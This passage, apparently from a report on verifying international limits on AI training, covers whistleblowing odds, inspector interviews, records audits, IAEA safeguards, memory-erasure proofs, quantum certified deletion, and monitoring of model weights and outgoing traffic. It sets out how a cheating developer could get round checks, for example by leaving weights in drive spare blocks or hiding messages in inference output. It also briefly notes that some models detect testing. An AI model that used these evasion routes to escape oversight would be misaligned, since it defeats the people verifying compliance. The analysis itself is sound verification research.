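Grimes deliberately kept the estimates low by counting everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 National Security Agency employees for PRISM. If only 300 of them had known, the PRISM rate would be about 0.04%. But all three secrets came out, and including secrets that never did would lower the estimates. Regular private meetings with inspectors might raise q well above these figures, but nobody has measured by how much.

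The formula also assumes that each person decides independently. In a coercive state, the same security service vets all the staff, watches them and can threaten their families, so whatever silences one of them probably silences the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has such control, and that q is only 0.01% if it does. The chance of a report from 200 people then falls from 87% to 44%, and a year of silence lowers the 10% prior only to about 6%. With 1,000 people, the chance of a report is still only 55%. The real chances may be lower, because a state that plans a violation will choose loyal people for it. Nearly three quarters of Beri and Baker's cases took place in the United States, so they offer little guidance on how people behave under such pressure.

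### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can expose a violation even when the employees involved do not want to report it. Inspectors can question employees separately about the same details, such as when a project began, which machines it used and who worked on it, and compare their answers with one another and with the declaration. Employees who lie would have to agree on all of these details beforehand to avoid contradicting one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

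Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But an official in the room could frighten the witness. In Iraq, most people whom inspectors asked for private interviews did not accept the terms. Polygraphs are unlikely to solve this. The CIA requires its staff to take them, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. A contradiction about a date or a machine is more useful than a polygraph result because inspectors can check it against documents.

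National intelligence services can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. They can intercept communications, recruit sources inside a project, and look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, which have decades of experience with it. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have an interest in exposing the other's violations.

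Intelligence is less useful for convincing third parties because they usually can't examine the source. It is most valuable when it leads inspectors to a building, document or person they can check themselves, as it did in South Africa.

A treaty can also protect some of this work. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses forbade interference with the other side's own monitoring, such as by satellite, and seven prohibited concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two parties, so including them in a treaty among many countries would be new.

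### The paper trail of a past run

A large training run leaves records in several departments and usually in several companies. Each record is more useful if someone other than the owner has a copy.

| Record | Who else may have a copy | Contradiction to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Chip sellers, customs offices, banks | The company paid for more chips than it declared |
| Power bills | The utility | Consumption stayed high while the chips were supposedly idle |
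| Job logs | Cloud providers, backup services | Jobs ran that belong to no declared project |
| Staff rosters | Tax and pension offices | A large training team has no model to show for its work |
| Data acquisition | Publishers, data-labelling firms | The company bought data that no declared model used |

Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s declares that they were idle for 30 days of a past 90-day quarter. The site draws about 10 megawatts when the chips are working, so it would use 21,600 megawatt-hours if they ran for all 90 days. If it drew a third as much when idle, the bill should show about 16,800. A bill for 21,600 would suggest that the chips had also run during the 30 days declared idle, which is long enough for about 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The inspectors would then ask for the job logs from those days and interview the people on the roster. The explanation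 might be innocent, such as a customer's job that someone forgot to list, but the customer should have records of that job too.

Records are much weaker evidence about small runs. The same chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and the extra electricity would be about 3% of the quarter's total, an increase that hot weather might also explain. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the chips for most of a year and would be hard to remove from the accounts.

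As broader checks, Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors examine whether the money entering and leaving an organisation adds up, and whether its declared activities make sense for it. For example, a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would need to explain why. Scher proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This is inexpensive, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator.

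Forgers would have to change every copy of a record consistently. A company acting alone would find that very hard, but a government could order its own utilities, banks and tax offices to help. Records held abroad are therefore the most trustworthy, especially those of foreign chip sellers, though a state that makes its own chips may leave few records abroad. Companies routinely delete old files, so governments should order them to preserve their records as soon as negotiations begin.

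Verifiers can also use the finished model as evidence if they can test it. A model that performs much better than its declared training can explain may come from an undeclared run or an undisclosed method. However, Scher points out that researchers cannot yet reliably predict how abilities follow from training, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. An unexpectedly good result therefore justifies further questions but does not prove a violation.

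### How the IAEA judges a whole state

The IAEA must also combine incomplete evidence into a judgement about an entire country. Until 1991 it concentrated on the nuclear material that states declared. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe in *IAEA Safeguards* how the discovery of Iraq's secret activities changed this. In its statement for 1991, the agency admitted that violations could escape detection, particularly at undeclared facilities. In 1997 its board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. South Africa later accepted the protocol.

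IAEA analysts now identify every technically feasible way a state could obtain material for a bomb, whether through declared plants, secret ones or both, and the agency looks for evidence of each. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, divides that evidence into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information, such as news, scientific articles and tips from other governments. The analysts compare the streams for inconsistencies. One of their tools searches open sources twice a day for relevant items, which analysts check by hand. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

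The most favourable result is the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It is available only to states with an Additional Protocol, and South Africa first received it for 2010. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first complete its evaluation and find no indication that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere. For a state without the protocol, the agency can conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

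The IAEA thus infers its broader conclusion from finding nothing, but the conclusion's standard wording does not give the probability that the agency would have found a secret programme. The agency acknowledged in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

The conclusion also covers only one year at a time. For 2019, the agency could not repeat it for one state that had previously received it, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). For 2025, the agency drew the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Ukraine did not receive it because inspectors could not reach some of its declared material during the war. They found nothing that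 pointed to a weapons programme, so a missing conclusion does not mean that a state is accused of a violation.

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. Of the three she discusses in detail, a public database of open-source information is the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre are the least feasible for now, since they require an international body with the power to demand them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual measurements automatically trigger challenge inspections, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

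*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises two objections to the IAEA as a model. The states that cause most concern can decline the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and inspectors can measure uranium but have no comparable physical quantity that shows what an AI model can do. An AI agreement could meet the first objection by making that access compulsory. The second applies less to limits on training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. A more serious difficulty is that a state can obtain a frontier model without any training by stealing the weights, whereas every route to a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium.

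### Small teams doing forbidden research

The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers build equally capable models with fewer chips. Scher, who led that draft, listed 28 mechanisms governments might use to verify compliance with such restrictions.

Small experiments are the main obstacle to proving that no undeclared training took place. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Owning eight chips would also be legal, because the MIRI draft requires registration only at 16. Even if each member of a covert team of ten had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the team would have only about a 10% chance of being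 exposed that year.

Other facts make the verifier's job easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a verifier to interview a good share of them. Scher speculates that criminal penalties might reduce total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 30,000 people had worked in the field, 1% would still equal 300 full-time researchers.

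Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as AI systems that review code for forbidden research and report only compliance-related findings to inspectors. Inspectors could also check whether training on monitored clusters uses undeclared methods. A covert team that discovered a better method might then be unable to use it on the largest machines.

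That check would not cover secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem. They would become more dangerous if AI systems could do most AI research before an agreement took effect, because a covert project would then need chips but very few staff who could report it.

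## Proving that a device has been erased

Neither employees' testimony that their company deleted a model nor a log of the command shows what is in a machine's memory afterwards. Reading the memory isn't enough either, because an inspector has to read it through the owner's software, which could display zeros while the weights remain in place. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by making the device store so much new data that the old data no longer fits.

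### Filling the memory with random data

In the simplest version, the verifier generates a random string as long as the device's whole memory, sends it to the device and asks for it back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) notes that this exchange is enough to prove erasure if no outsider can interfere or help the device.

It works because random data cannot be compressed. Suppose the memory holds N bits and the device secretly keeps k bits of its old contents. It then has N − k bits left for the verifier's string. That space can be in 2^(N − k) different states, but the verifier could have sent any of 2^N strings, all equally likely. The device can therefore give the right answer for at most one string in 2^k:

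P(pass) ≤ 2^(−k)

In effect, the device has to guess the k bits it had no room for. If it keeps 20 bits, it passes about once in a million attempts. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 5 × 10^12 bits, so a device that kept them would have practically no chance of passing.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the device's hardware or software, but does have to know how much memory the device has and be sure that the device cannot keep the string anywhere else. The proof also covers only the device being tested, so it doesn't rule out that the owner copied the weights to another device beforehand.

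### Sending less data and computing more

Computer scientists developed these protocols for cheap networked devices such as sensors, whose owners want to remove malicious software before installing something new. Perito and Tsudik published the first one in 2010. In their protocol, the device returns a short fingerprint of the random string instead of the string itself. The last bits of the string are the key for calculating the fingerprint, so the device cannot start the calculation until it has received the whole string. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) surveys the field and points out that the original security argument was informal. Karame and Li's more efficient 2015 version has no formal proof either.

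Both protocols require the verifier to send as much data as the memory can hold. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced that data with a short random seed, from which the device computes the filler itself. The verifier sends far less data, but the argument about guessing no longer applies, because anyone with the seed can recreate the filler. A cheating device could discard part of the filler, keep old data in the space, and recompute the missing part when the verifier asks for it. The proof therefore works only if recomputing the missing part takes longer than the verifier is willing to wait.

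To make recomputation slow, the device arranges the filler as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point has a label, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the point's number and the labels of all the points with arrows leading to it. A device that has deleted one label may have to recompute a long chain of others to recover it. In the 2011 protocol, the computing time grows with the square of the memory size. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias reduced this growth to slightly faster than proportional, but could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

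These protocols all required the device to be isolated during the test. Perito and Tsudik wanted to do this by jamming the radio signals of nearby devices, but Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal in some frequency bands. He proved that no protocol can work if an outside attacker can be right next to the verifier, but that one can work if the attacker has to stay some minimum distance away. His proof did not establish how likely a cheating device was to pass.

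Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) answered that question in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They allow the device a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, which can even refill the device's memory between questions. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and accepts the answer only if it arrives before the distant helper could have replied. If the device has dropped a share s of the blocks, it passes r such challenges with the probability

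P(pass) = (1 − s)^r

Bursuc and colleagues prove that no other way of cheating does much better if the blocks are long enough. With 71 challenges, a device that has dropped 10% of the blocks passes 0.06% of the time, but one that has dropped 1% passes 49% of the time. Random challenges are much worse at detecting small remnants than asking for the whole string, so the verifier needs more challenges to compensate.

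### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small processors used in household devices. The verifier was a laptop about one metre away, connected by Bluetooth. The researchers tried up to six versions of the hash function and erased 2 KB on two of the devices and up to 8 KB on the third. The table gives the results for 8 KB with the fastest hash function. Bursuc and colleagues' three protocols used 71 challenges each, enough to guarantee 90% erasure with 99.9% confidence.

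| Protocol | What the verifier sends | Needs isolation | Share erased | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Random data | Yes | All | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li | Random data | Yes | All | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Seed | Yes | All | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Seed | Yes | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Random data | No | 90% | 29.7 s |
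| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | Seed | No | 90% | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | Seed | No | 90% | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best on all three devices. Sending the data was slow on this device because every message went through a complicated version of Bluetooth. On the other two devices, which had simpler radio modules, Perito and Tsudik's protocol took less than three seconds for 2 KB, and most of the protocols that compute the filler took longer.

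The experiment tested speed, and it shows that the protocols are practical on cheap hardware. To keep the comparison simple, Gil-Pons and colleagues erased only a fixed block of memory. On the device used for the 8 KB test, the code for one hash function, BLAKE3, took up about 21 KB, which the device could not erase because it needed the code to run the protocol.

### From kilobytes to terabytes

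A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory, 80 million times as much as the largest block in that experiment. A verifier could fill this memory with random data in about 13 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, and could fill 30 TB of storage in ten minutes. These figures count only the time on the link and assume that the server can store data as fast as it arrives.

Drives often can't sustain their advertised writing speed. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from Amodo Design, samdorey describes filling a 1 TB solid-state drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GB, and the average over the whole drive was about 160 MB per second. At that rate, writing 30 TB would take about two days on a single drive, or six hours on eight drives in parallel. Newer drives would probably be faster.

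The post is mainly about erasing AI servers with the graph method. Applying the method directly would be very slow, because the device has to compute many labels that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 GB as a single graph would require computing about 2,000 labels for each one stored and take 61 hours on the processor tested. Splitting the memory into many smaller graphs reduces the work, but each graph must still be deep enough that a cheater cannot recompute a label in time. The calculation allows one millisecond per answer, in which the processor can compute about 40,900 hashes, and recomputing a label requires at least 65,536.

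On these assumptions, erasing all the memory in one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200, a newer system than the H100, would take 43 minutes excluding disks and could take over 24 hours including 15 TB of disks. Hardware that computed the hashes only 1.6 times as fast could beat the timeout and cheat. A shorter timeout would make cheating harder, and samdorey expects that real answers would need far less than a millisecond.

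The 43-minute figure is extrapolated from hashing speeds measured on Nvidia H200s and a server processor. The complete erasure program ran only on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. The team had not yet calculated how long the challenges would take on a large server or tried writing to many disks at once. It also had no method for the memory in network switches.

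### Where old data could survive

Some memory has to hold the program that does the erasing. Ordinary operating systems also hide physical memory from programs and move data to disk when space runs short, so the team built a stripped-down version of Linux for the Raspberry Pi. The team hopes to leave less than about 1 GB unwiped on a large machine. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 1,250 eight-chip servers, and if each kept 1 GB, together they could hold 1.25 TB, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

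Memory that the verifier doesn't know about is a more basic problem. If a device has 31 TB of storage and the verifier fills only 30 TB, the device can keep 1 TB of old data and still answer every challenge correctly. Inspectors would have to compare each machine with its technical specifications and take apart a random sample to check that the specifications are accurate.

Solid-state drives have such hidden space even without tampering. Their flash memory generally cannot overwrite data in place, so when a user changes a file, the drive writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old one as invalid. It also keeps spare blocks to spread the wear. Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, explain that the drive's controller can access these blocks but users cannot, and that old data can remain there long after deletion. Spare blocks equal to 2.3% of a 30 TB store would be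 enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's weights. A verifier who fills every address the drive offers might not overwrite them.

A fast connection to a helper also defeats the proof, and in a data centre the helper can be the server in the next rack. A signal in optical fibre can travel to a computer 100 km away and back in one millisecond, so the timeout in the 43-minute estimate would not exclude a neighbouring server. Data-centre switches add only microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). Most existing tests need a probe very close to the memory.

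*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that has worked at closer range. The researchers placed random data in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for AI, and then asked at unpredictable moments for a hash that required many scattered reads. The answer takes longer if the owner has moved the data to the host computer's memory, because the connection is slower. The researchers call the result an indicator rather than a proof. They accept that the owner could pass the task to another GPU of the same model, which an erasure test would have to rule out.

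Until better timing tests exist, the verifier could disconnect the server from everything else during the test or erase all connected machines at the same time. If the machines were erased one after another, the owner could move the old data to one that had already passed. Each machine would also need different random data, since otherwise they could share one copy. For 1,250 servers, this would require a separate fast link to each, because a single 400-gigabit link would need more than four hours to fill their accelerator memory in turn.

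### Sanitisation standards and physical destruction

Companies that dispose of old drives usually follow established standards. The best known come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) replaced a 2014 version. The guidelines are meant to make access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. They now largely leave detailed techniques to other standards, especially IEEE 2883 from the engineering association IEEE.

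NIST (2015) set out three levels of sanitisation. Clearing a drive overwrites every location a user can address, but misses the spare blocks in flash memory. Purging uses stronger methods, such as commands built into the drive, that should prevent data recovery even in a laboratory. An owner can also delete the key of an encrypted drive, which takes only moments. Destroying a drive makes it permanently unusable.

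These methods protect an honest owner's data from outsiders. Under a treaty the owner is the suspect, so several of them are much weaker. An owner who deletes an encryption key may have copied it first, and a purge command is only as trustworthy as the drive's internal software. A certificate that a company followed the standard would therefore give a rival government little more assurance than the company's own word.

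The memory clearing built into GPUs has the same weakness. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. In the chip's confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data from the machine's operator, the driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the chip. This processor checks each signature, overwrites the memory with zeros and reports when it has finished. The reports are unprotected, so someone who controls the host computer could manipulate them. Most of the system is also closed to outside inspection, and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, which a state could carry out on its own chips. Built-in clearing is quick and useful day to day, but a rival would have to trust both Nvidia and the chip's owner.

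Physical destruction requires much less trust, because inspectors can watch it and it also destroys the spare blocks. It has to be thorough, since a small fragment of a dense memory chip can still hold a lot of data. According to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a vendor's guide, IEEE 2883 no longer counts shredding as destruction. Inspectors would therefore do better to insist on melting or incineration.

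For a one-off deletion, destroying the drives seems better than a proof of secure erasure. The drives are worth far less than the accelerators, whose main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Inspectors could remove and destroy every drive, disconnect the remaining hardware from all power, including batteries, and wait for the memory to clear. They would still have to check the small permanent memory chips that hold settings and internal software. Proofs of secure erasure are more useful when the owner wants to keep the drives or when the machines have to stay in service.

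### Wiping clusters while they run

If an agreement permits inference but limits training, the verifier may want to erase running clusters repeatedly. Tapping the network and rerunning computations can show that most of a server's output came from the declared model, but small errors in these checks leave room for secret messages. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer who uses such messages for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Monitored servers secretly run these attempts, which take most of the computation, and a hidden data centre calculates the updates to the weights.

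The monitored servers then need regular copies of the updated model. If the verifier limits traffic into each rack to 100 KB per second, a 3 GB part of the model takes more than eight hours to arrive. Wiping the memory before then destroys the incomplete copy, so the developer has to start again. After each wipe, the developer reloads the approved model through a separate fast connection that accepts nothing else.

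The wipe has to cover almost all of the memory. A rack with 100 of Nvidia's B100 chips has 19.2 TB of accelerator memory, so a secret 1 GB model would occupy only 0.005% of it. By the formula for random challenges, the verifier would need nearly 60,000 challenges for a 95% chance of detecting that much missing filler, which would take about a minute at one millisecond each. Memory that no wipe can reach is a greater difficulty, because even 1 GB left on each of several machines in the rack would be too much.

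Frequent wipes also take up working time. The table shows how much data a leak of 100 KB per second could transfer between wipes, and how much time the cluster would lose if every wipe took 43 minutes, the estimate for a GB200 tray without disks.

| Working time between wipes | Largest secret delivery | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 MB | 90% |
| 1 hour | 360 MB | 42% |
| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 8% |
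| 24 hours | 8.6 GB | 3% |

The essay recommends wiping every few minutes, which would be impossible at this speed. Sending random data might be much faster if the servers had no disks. A server with 640 GB of accelerator memory and 2 TB of ordinary memory would fill in under a minute over its own 400-gigabit link, though reloading the model would take more time. samdorey also suggests moving storage out of the compute trays. The disks would then need separate monitoring, because someone could hide a secret model on them during the wipe.

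Developers might respond by dividing a model into parts small enough to arrive between wipes. With a wipe every minute, each part could be at most about 5 MB, so a 100 GB model would need 20,000 of them. According to the essay, no known frontier-level model works this way, but there seems to be no strong reason why one couldn't. Wiping would therefore be most effective at slowing secret training that uses today's methods, and verifiers would have to wipe more often if developers learned to work with smaller parts.

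## Proving that no copy of the weights remains

Suppose a developer has agreed to destroy a model, and inspectors watch the developer erase every server and melt every drive in its data centre. An engineer could have copied the weights a year earlier to a drive that is now in another city. Copying a file doesn't change it, and *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) notes that "a perfect copy leaves no evidence", so no measurement in the data centre can settle whether this happened.

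A cleverer test would not help. Imagine an honest developer who does whatever the verifier asks, such as answering questions, running programs and overwriting memory. A dishonest developer first copies the weights to a drive outside the verifier's reach, and from then on does exactly the same as the honest one. The hidden drive plays no part in the exchange. The verifier therefore receives the same messages from both developers, with the same probabilities, and any rule for accepting a deletion must treat them alike:

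P(accept | copy kept) = P(accept | no copy kept)

When a check's detection probability equals its false alarm rate, its result gives no evidence about whether a hidden copy exists. By Bayes' rule, a verifier who put the chance of a hidden copy at 10% before the deletion should still put it at 10% afterwards. A proof of secure erasure shows that one device no longer holds the file, but it can't change the probability that a hidden copy exists elsewhere.

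The argument depends on the developer having had a chance to read the weights and move them somewhere the verifier wasn't watching. Every remedy has to remove that opportunity. Continuous monitoring leaves no unwatched period, a limit on outgoing data restricts how much the developer can move out, and encryption makes a stolen file unreadable. Quantum physics can also make some kinds of data impossible to copy.

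*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". One reason is that during ordinary training, developers usually spread many copies of the weights across different hardware and save numerous checkpoints.

### Quantum certified deletion

Someone who returns or deletes an encrypted file may have kept a copy, and can read it if the key later leaks. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts this with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't read its contents later, even if the key leaks. The paper's scheme replaces part of the encrypted file with quantum states, which in general nobody can copy.

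The sender stores random bits in qubits, the basic units of quantum information. A qubit can hold a bit in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the basis the sender used reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The sender picks a random basis for each qubit and keeps the choices secret. The bits in one basis form a mask that hides the message, and the bits in the other serve as tests.

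To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the test basis and sends back the results. The sender checks the results for the test qubits. If they are correct, the recipient has almost certainly measured the other qubits in the test basis too, which destroys the mask.

A cheating recipient wants to spare the qubits that hold the mask, but doesn't know which they are. Suppose half of the qubits are tests, and the recipient measures 20 qubits in the wrong basis to learn part of the mask. Each has a 50% chance of being a test, and a test measured this way gives a wrong answer half the time. The recipient therefore escapes detection 75% of the time on each qubit, but only 0.3% of the time on all 20. The actual scheme tolerates some errors because real devices are noisy, and scrambles the mask so that knowing a few of its bits is useless.

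The sender must keep the decryption key secret until the proof of deletion has arrived. A recipient who had both the key and the qubits could read the message without disturbing them and then carry out a perfect deletion.

Cryptographers have since extended the idea. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) adapted it to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes schemes by Khurana and Bartusek in which a deleted message stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. Goyal and Raizes designed a test that shows whether anyone has stolen usable quantum data from a server and leaves the data intact. Only the person who encrypted the data can run their test, but *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing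 It* (2026) describes a version that anyone can run.

Certified deletion also needs fewer qubits than it once did. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* that earlier schemes with the standard guarantee needed many qubits for each protected bit, and more for higher security. Their scheme needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit for long messages. Even so, protecting a file the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights would take more than five trillion qubits, which the recipient would have to keep intact until the deletion.

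Better hardware would not make the method work for AI weights, because it protects only a message that the recipient has never held in ordinary form. Developers train models on ordinary chips, which read and rewrite the weights as ordinary numbers at every step. If a developer later encoded the finished file in qubits and destroyed them, the proof would not cover any earlier files. Running the model on ordinary chips would also require decoding the weights into an ordinary file.

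This limit applies even to the quantum schemes. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes a scheme in which a user without quantum equipment prepares the protected data on a quantum server by exchanging ordinary messages with it. Kalai and Raizes think this version probably can't protect deleted data against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the record of those messages determines the quantum state and nobody can prove that the record is gone.

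### Custody from the first training step

The main practical remedy is to monitor the weights from the moment they are created. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to prevent weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. They suggest this for agreements on how models may be used, since a verifier who wants to monitor a model's use has to know about every running copy. A verifier who wants to confirm a later deletion also has to know about every copy.

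The verifier would need a register of copies. Cankaya proposes that developers give at least one independent body a commitment to every checkpoint, both during and after training. The verifier could then keep a material balance for copies:

copies made = copies present + copies destroyed under observation

There would be so many copies of the weights that software would have to do most of the counting. If a developer saved a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 every hour during a 60-day training run, it would make 1,440 checkpoints, or about 970 terabytes at one byte per parameter. After training, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies of the model at once, each on two eight-chip servers.

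A register lists only the copies that somebody recorded, so inspectors should also count the storage drives and check their serial numbers against a list of registered drives. If no drive may leave the site until inspectors have destroyed it, nobody can carry out a secret copy on a registered drive. Inspectors would also have to search people and equipment for unregistered drives.

Encryption can protect against copies that escape anyway, if the weights are encrypted whenever they are outside the chips' memory and two parties jointly hold the key. In the simplest arrangement, the developer and the verifier each hold a random string of 256 bits, and the key combines the two strings bit by bit. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key. To retire the model, the verifier destroys its string, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any the verifier never knew about.

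This has an advantage over asking the owner of an encrypted drive to delete the key, because the verifier knows what it did with its own string and doesn't have to believe anyone else's account. But the developer has to accept that the verifier could disable the model at any time.

However, the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model at a practical speed, so some device inside the cluster has to combine the two strings and decrypt the file. That device must hide the full key and the decrypted weights from the developer, who owns the building. Barnett warns that an attacker might extract weights from secure hardware by measuring its physical side effects, and that a developer would find this much easier than an outsider. Chung and colleagues add that a leaked key or better codebreaking could expose an encrypted file long after its supposed deletion. Shared keys are therefore extra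 protection for weights that are already under physical guard.

### Limiting what can leave

A cluster that serves customers has to send data out, so the verifier can't cut its outgoing connection but can limit how much data passes through it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

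The time needed to move a model is its size in bits divided by the rate. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5.6 × 10^11 bits. At 5 kilobits per second:

(70 × 10^9 × 8 bits) / (5,000 bits per second) = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.5 years

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) uses this example to argue that a verifier can tolerate a small leak. It estimates that guards, enclosures, sensors and surprise inspections could limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits per second, using equipment that costs less than 1% as much as the cluster. That estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet tested the complete system.

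The table shows how quickly the protection disappears at higher rates.

| Unnoticed outgoing rate | 70 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 34 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | 65 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 6.5 days | 62 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 9 minutes |

These times assume that the thief sends the file at full size. If compression reduced the smaller model to a quarter of its size without ruining it, the thief could send it out at 5 kilobits per second in less than 11 months. A limit slows a theft down, so the verifier has to compare the delay with how long the model will remain on the site.

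The permitted traffic is harder to limit than hidden traffic, because there is so much of it. In Cankaya and colleagues' example for their gateway, a cluster of 200,000 chips sends out 400 million tokens a second. If its owner could hide one bit in every hundred tokens, 4 megabits per second would leave unnoticed, enough to send out the 70-billion-parameter model in about 39 hours. To keep the leak within 5 kilobits per second, the verifier would have to ensure that the owner could hide no more than one bit in every 80,000 tokens.

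The gateway is designed to reduce this room for hidden data. It evens out the timing of packets and overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender could otherwise choose freely. The text itself has to be checked later by rerunning the declared model, and any unexplained difference between the text and the rerun's output could contain hidden data.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes reducing the permitted traffic as well. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a data centre can operate under a limit tight enough to slow the theft of the weights. For the most capable models, the paper suggests a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model outside the protected area would ask the protected model questions, receive answers of only a few bits, and write the full text for the user. This would suit a model that the parties expect to destroy later, provided that customers could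 accept the restrictions.

### Custody that begins too late

These measures protect the weights only from the day they start. At 10 gigabits per second, one unmonitored minute is enough to copy the smaller model in the table, and even five years of perfect monitoring afterwards would not show whether anyone had done so. Barnett likewise notes that if a government begins surveillance after learning that a developer has trained a dangerous model, someone may already have taken the weights.

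Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that someone copied a model before monitoring began, and a 2% chance of theft in each later year without monitoring. Five years of perfect monitoring would remove the later risk, which adds up to almost 10%, but would not reduce the original 10%. To reduce that, the verifier would need evidence about the earlier period, such as network logs that an outsider had stored or testimony from staff who had access. Iraq faced the same problem when it had to account for weapons it had destroyed in secret.

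Once anyone can download a model's weights, guarding them is pointless. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to intervene if a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, but verifying that nobody in the group has passed them on would be extremely difficult.

An agreement could therefore realistically promise verified deletion only for models trained after monitoring began. For older models, it could require the developer to delete all known copies. This would at least leave fewer places to steal them from, but the parties would have to accept that hidden copies might exist.

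### Running a hidden copy

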